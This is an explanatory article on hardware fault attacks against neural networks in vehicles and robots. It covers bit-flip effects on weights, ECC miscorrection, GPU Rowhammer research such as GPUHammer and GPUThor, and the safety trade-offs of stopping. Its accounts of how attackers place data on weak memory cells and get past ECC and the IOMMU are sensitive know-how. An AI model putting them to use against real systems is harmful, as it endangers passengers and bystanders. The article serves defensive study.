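# Fault attacks on neural networks in autonomous vehicles and robots

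## What is a fault attack on a neural network in a vehicle or robot?

A fault attack deliberately disturbs computer hardware so that it stores or computes a wrong value. Attacks on neural networks usually target the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. The smallest fault is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the program code or the sensors. The network keeps running, but some of its outputs are now wrong, and in a car, drone or robot arm those outputs control movement.

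Engineers also cause faults on purpose to test how a product responds. The term "fault injection" covers both the test and the attack.

### From camera frame to steering wheel

The driving system openpilot is a convenient example because its maker, comma.ai, publishes the code. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one version works. In the perception stage, a neural network named Supercombo takes in a camera frame, along with radar and GPS data, and outputs the shape of the lane, the distance and speed of the car ahead, and a predicted path. Planning software then works out how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate or brake over the next few seconds. Control software converts the plan into commands for that model of car and sends them over the CAN bus, the wiring that links a car's computers,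 to the actuators (the steering motor, brakes and engine).

Neural networks have since taken over more of these stages. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, a learned model replaced the hand-written planner in 2025, and the network still draws lane lines, but mostly for display. Some robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements without a separate planner. As the network takes over more stages, less ordinary code remains between a corrupted weight and a motor.

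openpilot is driver assistance, which means that a human must supervise the car at all times. In automated driving the system does all the driving within set conditions, for instance on certain roads or in certain weather. The difference matters a good deal here. A driver who is paying attention may catch a bad steering command, whereas an automated car has to cope without one and bring itself to a safe state, such as being parked off the road.

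The weights exist in several copies. When the machine is off, they are in a file on flash storage. At start-up, software copies them into main memory (DRAM), where each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away and must be refreshed regularly, as *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) explains. For every frame, the processor copies weights into the small, fast memory on the chip itself (SRAM, which includes the caches) and multiplies them with the incoming data. *SqueezeDet* (2016), which presents a compact object detector for driving, explains that on-chip memory uses about a hundredth of the energy DRAM does but needs more transistors per bit, so chips carry little of it, 16 megabytes in the paper's example. Weights that do not fit must be fetched from DRAM again. Supercombo has millions of weights, and they stay in DRAM while the car drives.

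All this can happen at any stage that contains a neural network. A hand-written planner or controller has no weights, but a bit flip can also change its variables and settings, which are stored in the same memory.

### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Most follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. For example, a particle strikes a memory cell (fault), a weight now holds the wrong number (error), and the car drifts out of its lane (failure). Papers on neural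 networks use these terms more loosely and often call the flipped bit itself a fault.

The distinction is useful because many errors never become failures. Software may overwrite the wrong value before anything reads it, the machine may never need it, or redundancy in the design may compensate for it. An image classifier has a lot of accidental redundancy because it outputs only the class with the highest score, so a modest disturbance to all the scores doesn't change the result. Driving networks have less. Zhao and colleagues point out that Supercombo's last layers compute physical quantities such as distance and speed as simple weighted sums, so a distortion that reaches those layers directly changes the numbers the planner uses.

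Failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. The computer may stop, which a simple watchdog timer will detect, or it may keep running and produce wrong results on time. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for a wrong result that raises no error.

### Accident or attack

Faults can have natural causes. In the autumn of 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 lost altitude sharply on a flight from Cancun, and several passengers were hurt. Airbus then ordered a software change on a large part of the A320 fleet because, according to Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), it had concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The computer involved was a conventional one, with no neural network. *SoK*, an introduction to fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a voting system that counted 4,096 extra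 votes after a cosmic ray hit it. One flipped bit in a binary counter can add exactly that number, which is 2 to the power of 12.

Low voltage also causes faults. Designers reduce the supply voltage to save energy, but *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that this can sharply raise the rate of bit errors in on-chip memory and arithmetic units. *CREATE* (2026), a study of robots and other embodied systems, simulated a chip's arithmetic circuits at reduced voltage and found frequent large errors in the high-order bits, because the signals for those bits travel the longest paths and arrive too late. Transistors also wear out with age. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Cerberus*, a design for memory protection, that permanent and intermittent faults from wear and manufacturing variation increasingly outnumber the one-off upsets that memory designers used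 to worry about.

An attacker can cause the same physical events, for example by Rowhammer (flipping bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows) or by glitching (briefly disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings). Even ageing can be deliberate. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) proposes an attack that wears out parts of an accelerator's arithmetic circuits early. Nobody could tell from one corrupted weight whether a cosmic ray or a person caused it. An attacker, however, can choose which bit to flip and sometimes when, and a few well-chosen flips can do more harm than hundreds of random ones.

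Two better-known attacks on neural networks do not tamper with the hardware. In an adversarial-input attack, someone alters what the sensors pick up, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign, and an intact network gives the wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, someone plants misleading examples in the training data, and the network learns wrong weights. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a hardware monitor for corrupted networks, describes bit flips in the weights as more insidious than altered inputs. A flip in main memory leaves the file on flash storage correct, so an inspector who checks only that file will find nothing wrong.

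### One frame or every frame

A fault can corrupt an activation, one of the millions of intermediate numbers that the network computes between receiving an image and producing an answer. The answer for that frame may then be wrong. The fault is transient in the ordinary sense, because the network computes new activations for the next frame and the error disappears.

By contrast, a flip in a stored weight leaves a wrong number that the network uses on every later frame, even if the disturbance itself lasts only an instant. Zhao and colleagues note that in their experiments, a momentary flip in DRAM becomes a lasting corruption of the model. At 20 frames a second, a weight that stays wrong for one minute is used to compute 1,200 outputs.

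| Where the wrong bit sits | What removes it |
|---|---|
| An activation | The next frame, in most networks |
| A weight's copy in on-chip memory | A fresh fetch of that weight from main memory |
| A weight in main memory | A reload of the model |
| A weight in the file on flash storage | A repair of the file; a restart only copies the error back in |

Some networks keep a short memory. The driving model in openpilot 0.11 works from the last two seconds of input, so a wrong value that entered this window could influence the steering until it dropped out.

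Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, observed a lasting corruption on real hardware. They put a small computer board in a proton beam while it classified pictures from a fixed set of ten. In one batch of 100, the first 61 answers were right and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the set contained no bird. The program kept running, answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log showed nothing related, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the batch, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The wrong answers ended with a scheduled reload of the accelerator and the model.

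This shows that a neural network can be stuck on one wrong answer while every ordinary health check looks fine. But the beam was far harsher than anything on a road, and the board had no special protection. The researchers could not tell where the corruption was, so it may not have been in a weight. They also could not show that the reload cured it, since the next batch failed to complete. The same campaign produced seven outright interruptions, which were obvious.

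### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage a bit flip does depends on the number format used to store the weight. The common formats, according to Rahaman and colleagues, are 32-bit floating point, 16-bit floating point (FP16 and BF16), and 8-bit integers.

A 32-bit floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent *e*, and 23 hold a fraction *f* between 0 and 1. For ordinary values the number is

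(−1)^sign × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127).

In 32-bit floating-point format, a weight of 0.5, or 2^−1, has an exponent field of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction field of zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 254 (11111110) and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping any other bit changes the weight far less. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last bit of the fraction gives roughly 0.50000006, a change too small to noticeably affect how a vehicle drives.

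The top exponent bit is dangerous because it is normally 0. It is 1 only in numbers of magnitude 2 or more, and trained weights are mostly smaller than that, so flipping it almost always makes the weight much larger. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) summarizes earlier simulations of whole networks, in which flips in the high exponent bits caused disproportionately large changes in the output. Among the 16-bit formats, BF16 keeps all eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one again turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, while FP16 has only five and the same flip gives 32,768.

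To save memory and time, many vehicles and robots run quantized models, whose weights are small integers, often 8 bits each (INT8). A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, and its top bit counts as −128. A weight of 3 is stored as 00000011. If a fault flips the top bit, the weight becomes 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125.

So the weight changes by 128 quantization steps, the most that a single bit flip can change such a weight. If one step stands for 0.01, the weight has gone from 0.03 to −1.25. A connection that contributed almost nothing now has nearly the largest negative weight the format allows. The 128-step limit applies only to the stored integers. The step size is also stored, often in floating point, and a bit flip there rescales every weight that shares it.

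The results of different experiments depend partly on which bits were flipped. *AFarePart* (2025) injected faults into the least significant bits of quantized weights, where flipping the last bit changes the weight by a single step. A network that tolerates these flips may still fail when more significant bits are flipped.

### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data and uses them to find and repair wrong bits. The usual scheme, described in *Reliable Associative Lookup in Content-Addressable Memory* (2026), adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which increases storage by 12.5%. A smaller version with 4 data bits and 4 check bits works the same way.

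The eight bits are numbered from 1 to 8. One check bit makes the total number of 1s even. The other three check bits are used in tests. If one of the first seven bits is wrong, the tests give its position in binary. Otherwise, they give zero.

- **Bit 5 flips.** The count of 1s is now odd, and the tests spell 5. The decoder flips bit 5 back, and the data is correct again.
- **Bits 5 and 6 flip.** The count is even, as it should be, but the tests give 3 instead of zero. This combination can only mean more than one wrong bit. The decoder reports an error but has no way to locate it.
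- **Bits 5, 6 and 7 flip.** The count is odd, and the tests spell 4. That is exactly the pattern that a single flip of bit 4 would leave, so the decoder flips bit 4, which was fine. Four bits are now wrong, and the memory reports a successful repair.

The third case is called miscorrection. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) explains that it happens because the calculation does not show how many bits are wrong, and the decoder flips whichever bit the result points to. With 64 data bits, some triple flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit and so raise an alarm, but others raise none.

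Combining two error-correcting codes can leave more errors undetected than using one. Many newer memory chips have a small correcting code of their own, in addition to the one in the processor's memory controller. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on one such pairing, in which the chip's code turned about 45% of double bit flips into triple flips, and the controller's code then miscorrected about 55% of those. As a result, roughly a quarter of double flips, which the controller alone would have detected, became silent data corruption. The DDR5 memory standard now restricts where a chip's miscorrections may fall to prevent this kind of interference.

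Zhao and colleagues chose double bit flips for their attack on openpilot because standard ECC does not correct them. ECC does normally detect them, so the effect on a car with such memory would depend largely on how the software responded to the detected error. Kim and colleagues note that low-cost and low-power systems often leave out the controller's ECC, and the main memory on Memon and colleagues' board had no ECC.

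Memory protection also can't detect errors that occur during a calculation, after the data has arrived intact. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs many neural networks, and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns in the corrupted results. ECC on the main memory would not have caught these errors because the inputs stored there were correct and it doesn't check the results of calculations.

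## Why do integrity, confidentiality and availability matter when a model moves a machine?

Computer security specialists divide what an attacker can damage into integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that data and calculations are as their owner intended, which for a neural network in a car or robot depends on correct weights and arithmetic. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read the data, and here it mainly concerns the weights. Availability means that the system works whenever someone needs it, so the network must produce a new output on time for every frame.

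The same properties matter for a bank's database, but a collision cannot be undone, while a bank can usually reverse a wrong payment the next day.

### How a wrong output becomes a wrong movement

Silent data corruption raises no alarm, so it can reach the motors. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to protect cars and drones from hardware faults, gives the example of an error in a control command that makes a vehicle accelerate when the software had decided to brake. The motor carries out the command unless another part of the car checks it against the scene outside.

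Wan and colleagues also introduced errors into individual parts of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured how often the final output changed. Three small programs near the end of the chain help turn a planned path into commands for the vehicle. Errors in these programs changed the final output about 20%, 71% and 80% of the time. The parts that process camera and laser data were much less sensitive. An error that starts close to the motors passes through fewer steps that might cancel it out. The three programs are ordinary code, so the percentages don't apply to neural networks.

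### What an attacker gains from the weights

Stealing a model's weights helps an attacker prepare, though the theft alone does not affect how a vehicle moves. With a copy of the model, the attacker can test bit flips on an ordinary computer before approaching a vehicle. If a whole fleet runs the same model, one stolen copy is enough to plan an attack on any vehicle in it.

The attack that Zhao and colleagues simulated on openpilot requires the model's weights, because its search starts by giving each weight a score, (gradient × weight)². The gradient measures how strongly the error in the predicted path responds to a small change in that weight. In their simulations, pairs of bit flips found by the search and triggered at dangerous moments caused collisions in most runs, while random pairs caused none.

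Zhao and colleagues could do their safety study without stealing openpilot's model, because it is public. Keeping a model secret also stops outsiders from looking for dangerous weaknesses in it.

Confidentiality and integrity can also fail together. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* describes how researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer on a graphics processor's page tables, the records that control access to its memory. An ordinary program could then read and change anything in that memory. Under certain conditions the researchers could extract the weights of a large language model, and they could also cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0%. An attacker could therefore use the same access to steal a model and to corrupt it, though the article mentions no test on a vehicle's computer.

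### When the outputs stop

If the driving software crashes or hangs, the machine keeps moving with no new commands. Wan and colleagues consider crashes and hangs less serious than silent corruption because other software can restart the process. A restart may even help because it reloads the model.

Whether a restart is good enough depends on how far the machine travels in the meantime. The vehicle in Wan and colleagues' example drives at 5.6 metres per second (about 20 km/h), brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and takes 0.164 seconds to get from sensing an obstacle to acting on it. Its stopping distance is

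*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 5.6 × 0.164 + 5.6²/(2 × 4) ≈ 0.9 + 3.9 = 4.8 metres.

If the process hangs just as the obstacle appears and takes one second to restart, the car needs another 5.6 metres, which more than doubles the distance. On a freeway at 30 metres per second, the car would travel 30 metres during that restart.

Protecting integrity can also reduce availability. One way to catch a transient error is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. If that doubled the 0.164 seconds, then by the same formula the car would need an extra 0.9 metres to stop every time, whether or not a fault had occurred.

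### Why not stop at the first sign of an error?

To keep a corrupted network from steering, a car can stop when it detects an error, but no detector is perfect. At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour. A detector that raises a false alarm on one frame in a million would stop the car about once every 14 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have 72 needless stops an hour. The designer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more real errors.

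Stopping a car whenever an error is detected also makes an attacker's job easier. The attacker can stop the car by causing any error that the detector notices, whereas steering it into another lane requires carefully choosing which bits to change.

A stopped vehicle is not necessarily safe. Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle enters when it can't continue, usually a standstill. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) follows an earlier definition that distinguishes this from a safe state, because the risk may still be higher than anyone has agreed to accept. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, make the same distinction. They collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, including hardware faults and cyberattacks, and describe the result as merely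 the least risky state available at that moment. That state may be quite safe on a road shoulder but very dangerous in a fast lane.

For other machines the answer follows mostly from mechanics.

| Machine | If its motors stop | A better fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm bolted to the floor | Brakes can hold it still | Usually none needed | Working brakes |
| Car on a quiet street | It blocks the lane | Park at the kerb | A few seconds of steering and braking |
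| Car in a fast lane | It becomes an obstacle | Drive to the shoulder or an exit | Perception and steering, perhaps for a minute |
| Drone with rotors | It falls | Land | Flight control all the way down |
| Balancing humanoid | It topples | Crouch or sit down | Balance control until it is down |

Stopping a robot arm is usually safe, but if the arm has pinned someone against a wall, stopping keeps them trapped. A drone needs power to stay in the air. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 50 metres falls for about 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 110 km/h.

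A humanoid has less time. It can be modelled as a stiff pole with all its mass one metre above the ankles. Without correction, a small lean *θ*₀ grows as *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the mass. A lean of one degree becomes about 11 degrees after one second, and by then the robot is well into a fall.

Every machine in the table except the arm needs some working control to reach its better fallback, so a check that shuts down the only computer on board removes the means of getting to safety. In fail-degraded operation, the machine instead keeps running at reduced performance, for example at low speed and only as far as the next exit, while keeping the risk acceptable. This requires part of the system to be unaffected by the fault.

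### Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic

Several fleets have already had mass stops. None of the published explanations involves an attack or a corrupted network, so these incidents are evidence of the consequences of stopping, not of fault attacks.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to pile up at about 5 p.m. and that some cars waited at intersections for an answer. The company suspended its service just before 6 p.m.

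Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest, at most 63. Waymo said the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car.

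In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the outage, Waymo wrote that its cars had, by its own count, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment. The trade-off is unusually clear, because a check intended to prevent wrong movements, which had worked in smaller outages, helped to block the streets in a large one.

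In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether this kind of pause should count as a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. On this view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so freeing one could depend on first moving another.

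The stoppage in Wuhan, China, was more dangerous because some of the cars were on fast roads. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. But Wang (2026) noted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that online videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped cars.

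The cause is less certain than for San Francisco. A July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the vehicles stop where they were. That would be another case of a safety response causing the harm, but this is a columnist's account, not an official finding. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, Baidu had not commented on the cause as of April, and the authorities had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles.

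A single car can also do harm by stopping in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way there. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and couldn't move out of the way.

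Such stoppages have continued. On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco for so long that some batteries ran flat, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after cars blocked flooded streets.

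A machine can also move wrongly when its model has not been corrupted. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. The state banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo said that its recent construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. Nothing in the report points to a hardware fault. An intact network can misjudge a construction zone, and on video its mistake might look much the same as one caused by a corrupted weight.

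### The Airbus A320 recall

The recall of late 2025 is closer to a fault attack in one respect, because a machine moved without a command and its manufacturer suspected corrupted data. The suspected cause of the corruption was the sun, and nobody has suggested an attacker. The affected part, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), ran no neural network.

Airbus did not name the aircraft, but Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) connects the recall to the JetBlue flight, which it dates to 30 October 2025. It reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus (2025) said only that radiation "may corrupt" the data, and *AD 2026-0134* (2026), a directive from the European aviation regulator EASA, calls a malfunction of the ELAC only a "possible contributing factor".

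Accounts of the severity also differ. EASA described a brief and limited loss of altitude followed by an uneventful flight, while Dawn reported injuries. EASA was more worried about a recurrence. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

The trade-off between integrity and availability is different in the air and on the ground. An airliner can't stop in mid-flight, and in this case the autopilot stayed engaged throughout. An aircraft on the ground can safely wait for a repair, so regulators could insist on integrity. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the order covered around 6,000 aircraft and disrupted airline schedules. Older aircraft needed new hardware. Newer ones needed a software change that essentially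 reversed a recent update, which suggests that the update had made the computer more vulnerable.

### Has a corrupted neural network hurt anyone?

Zhao and colleagues write that the effects of bit flips on driving networks "have already been implicated in real-world incidents". Two of the three works they cite in support are research papers about attacks, not road accidents. One covers bit flips combined with model training, and the other covers Rowhammer against graphics memory.

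The third is *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), an article about a lawsuit. In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed on a highway off-ramp in Oklahoma, killing one woman and seriously injuring another. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the car's electronic throttle control had caused it to accelerate. According to Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs as a software expert, Toyota blamed driver error, and its lawyer suggested that the driver had pressed the gas pedal instead of the brake.

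The throttle software ran 24 tasks that were all supposed to stay active. The plaintiffs' side argued that one flipped bit in the operating system's records could stop one of them while the others kept running. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, understood the testimony to mean that the control board had no hardware error correction, in which case such a flip could have gone uncorrected. That makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that a bit flipped on that off-ramp.

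The throttle control was also conventional software, with no neural network. The article therefore shows only that people have blamed a fatal crash on faulty car electronics and that a single bit flip was one proposed explanation, which is a much narrower claim than Zhao and colleagues make. Neither the article nor the JetBlue flight is evidence that a corrupted driving network has injured anyone, even if radiation did cause the injuries on that flight.

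The lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it may seem, because the evidence is easy to destroy. If a bit flipped only in main memory, an investigator who restarted the car's computer after a crash would find an intact network. To establish that a weight had been wrong, the investigator would need a copy of the memory from before the restart, or a log detailed enough to show that the intact model would have produced a different output from the same camera frames.

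## How can someone cause such faults in a vehicle's or robot's computer?

The two main methods, Rowhammer and glitching, require different kinds of access. For Rowhammer, the attacker has to get a program running on the machine but can be in another country. Glitching can start without one, but the attacker has to reach the circuit board, usually with the cover off.

### How Rowhammer works

DRAM holds its leaking charges in rows of cells. To read anything in a row, the memory chip has to open the whole row, and each opening makes the charges in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. This is normally harmless, because the chip refreshes every row about 30 times a second by reading each bit and writing it back at full strength. But if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in the next row can lose so much charge that the chip misreads it. The refresh then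 writes the wrong bit back, and the bit stays wrong until a program overwrites it.

Ordinary access control doesn't prevent Rowhammer attacks. The processor checks whether a program may use an address, and a Rowhammer program accesses only its own memory, which it is allowed to do. The errors occur in the victim's data, which is stored in adjacent memory.

An attacker can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells, and the number of weak cells varies widely between chips. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues hammered 16 vulnerable graphics cards of the same model and found between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. A weak cell also tends to flip in only one direction. On one card, 347 of 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1. This makes neural networks more vulnerable, because the most dangerous bit in a floating-point weight, the top exponent bit, is normally 0.

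The weak cells can't be moved, so the attacker has to get the victim's data stored in one. They first search their own program's memory for weak cells, then release that memory just before the victim's software requests some, so that the software puts its data there. Attacking a whole fleet this way is harder because the weak cells are in different places in every vehicle. Even with a stolen copy of the model, the attacker would have to search each vehicle's memory separately.

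Memory has become easier to hammer as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together. Hu and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which the number of row openings needed to cause a first bit flip fell by a factor of about 29 between DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. Manufacturers responded by building into the chips a small tracker that detects rows a program opens suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, and attackers have learned to hide the rows they need to hammer among many decoys.

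### From one wrong weight to control of the whole computer

For about a decade, researchers hammered the memory of ordinary processors and phones. Many neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose cards usually use a different type of memory, GDDR. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits on such a card by hammering. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card and found eight flips in the part of the memory they searched.

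Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is about what guessing would give. It was the top exponent bit of one of the model's 16-bit floating-point weights.

The 0.08% is the worst result of 50 attempts. In each attempt, Lin and colleagues shifted the model in memory by a random distance, so that the same weak cell fell on a different weight. But averaged over five models, the worst of just the first eight attempts removed more than 99% of the original accuracy.

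The damage depended heavily on the position of the weak cell. Of the four cells they tried, two lined up with the top exponent bit. The other two lined up with fraction bits, and flipping those changed no model's accuracy by as much as a tenth of a percentage point. In models with 32-bit weights, none of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and the damage was limited. All the models were image classifiers, the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) was off, and the attacker and the victim shared one card, as customers of a cloud service sometimes do.

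In the spring of 2026, three further attacks removed most of the dependence on luck. All three targeted the card's page tables rather than the weights. Page tables control access to the card's memory. If a flip makes one of the attacker's page-table entries point at another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to everything on the card. They can then read any weight and change it to any value without further flips.

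Teams working independently developed two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that both attacks took over the host computer through the graphics card, on two cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation. Both needed the computer's IOMMU to be off, which Schneier notes is the default BIOS setting. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Hu and colleagues needed 63 seconds on average to gain full access to the computer's memory.

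The third is the University of Toronto attack that could also steal a language model's weights, from the group that built GPUHammer. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on, by feeding false data to Nvidia's driver, the software that manages the card. They also changed one branch instruction in the Nvidia library that performs the network's matrix multiplications, which alone reduced the accuracy of models that used the library to zero. Comparing every weight in memory with the original would not have revealed this change, because the weights were intact.

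None of these attacks worked with ECC on. Many users leave it off because it reduces usable memory and slows the card, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

### GPUThor and error correction

ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they produced only a handful of flips in a gigabyte. ECC cannot correct two flips in the same block, but with so few flips, that almost never happens.

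*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips than earlier attacks, which had used most of their memory accesses on decoy rows. It determines when the memory's tracker is monitoring accesses and concentrates on the rows that cause flips the rest of the time. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

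The paper reports that GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor on the most vulnerable card, the A5000, with GPUHammer on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both methods on the same cards, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many. On the A6000 without ECC, it cut the time for a complete takeover from nearly 22 hours to about one minute.

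There were so many flips that some fell in the same block. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. ECC was off during this count, but it would not have corrected these errors.

They could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud company that didn't offer the option. The Next Web's report *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack achieved a takeover on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The paper gives an estimate for the A5000 and only the number of double flips for the other two.

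On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers hammered four banks (sections of memory) that together hold about 1% of the card's memory. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each error stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. In a cloud data centre, where a reset can take about 20 minutes, an attacker who kept hammering would make the machine unavailable more than a fifth of the time. If the same thing happened to the processor that runs a car's perception, the car would lose its perception about once an hour, each time until the reset finished.

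They also recorded one triple flip that ECC miscorrected without raising an alarm. That flip was enough to take over the host computer, even with the IOMMU on, but one case is too few to estimate how often this happens.

An attacker can exploit even the errors that ECC detects, because the driver responds too late. After ECC found a double flip, programs on the card kept running for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them, and they could still use the corrupted data. The attack takes less than one millisecond of that time to take over the host, provided that the IOMMU is off.

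An attack on a card with ECC took about four days of searching to prepare and under two minutes to carry out. Nvidia still recommends ECC but has since advised combining it with the IOMMU and other measures, according to a notice by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research.

### Which cards showed no flips?

The RTX A6000 is the best card for comparing the attacks because all five worked on it. Lin and colleagues collected the flip counts below in GPUThor.

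| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 | Worked with ECC on? | Tested cards with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | No | A100, laptop RTX 3080 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | No | Not known |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | No | Laptop RTX 3080, L4 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | No | One of 17 RTX A6000s, all eight RTX 6000 Ada cards |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Yes, on the A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30, Ada workstation cards |

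It is hard to tell from a card's specifications whether it is vulnerable. The A10 has the same type of processor as the A6000 and also uses GDDR6 memory, but it showed no bit flips. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards, all with Samsung memory, and found flips in 16. The cards without flips may have better trackers or sturdier memory cells.

A better attack may still work on these cards. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte of memory on each, using patterns they had developed for the vulnerable cards. The flip counts on the A6000 also looked reassuringly low before 2026.

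### Could Rowhammer work on a driving computer?

Tesla's current driving computer, Hardware 4, uses GDDR6 memory, the same type as the vulnerable cards. It is reasonable to ask whether Hardware 4 is vulnerable too, but the memory type alone doesn't settle this, since the A10 and the L4 also use GDDR6. The previous version, Hardware 3, uses LPDDR4. Researchers have successfully hammered low-power memory of this general kind in phones, but those results are weak evidence about a particular board in a car.

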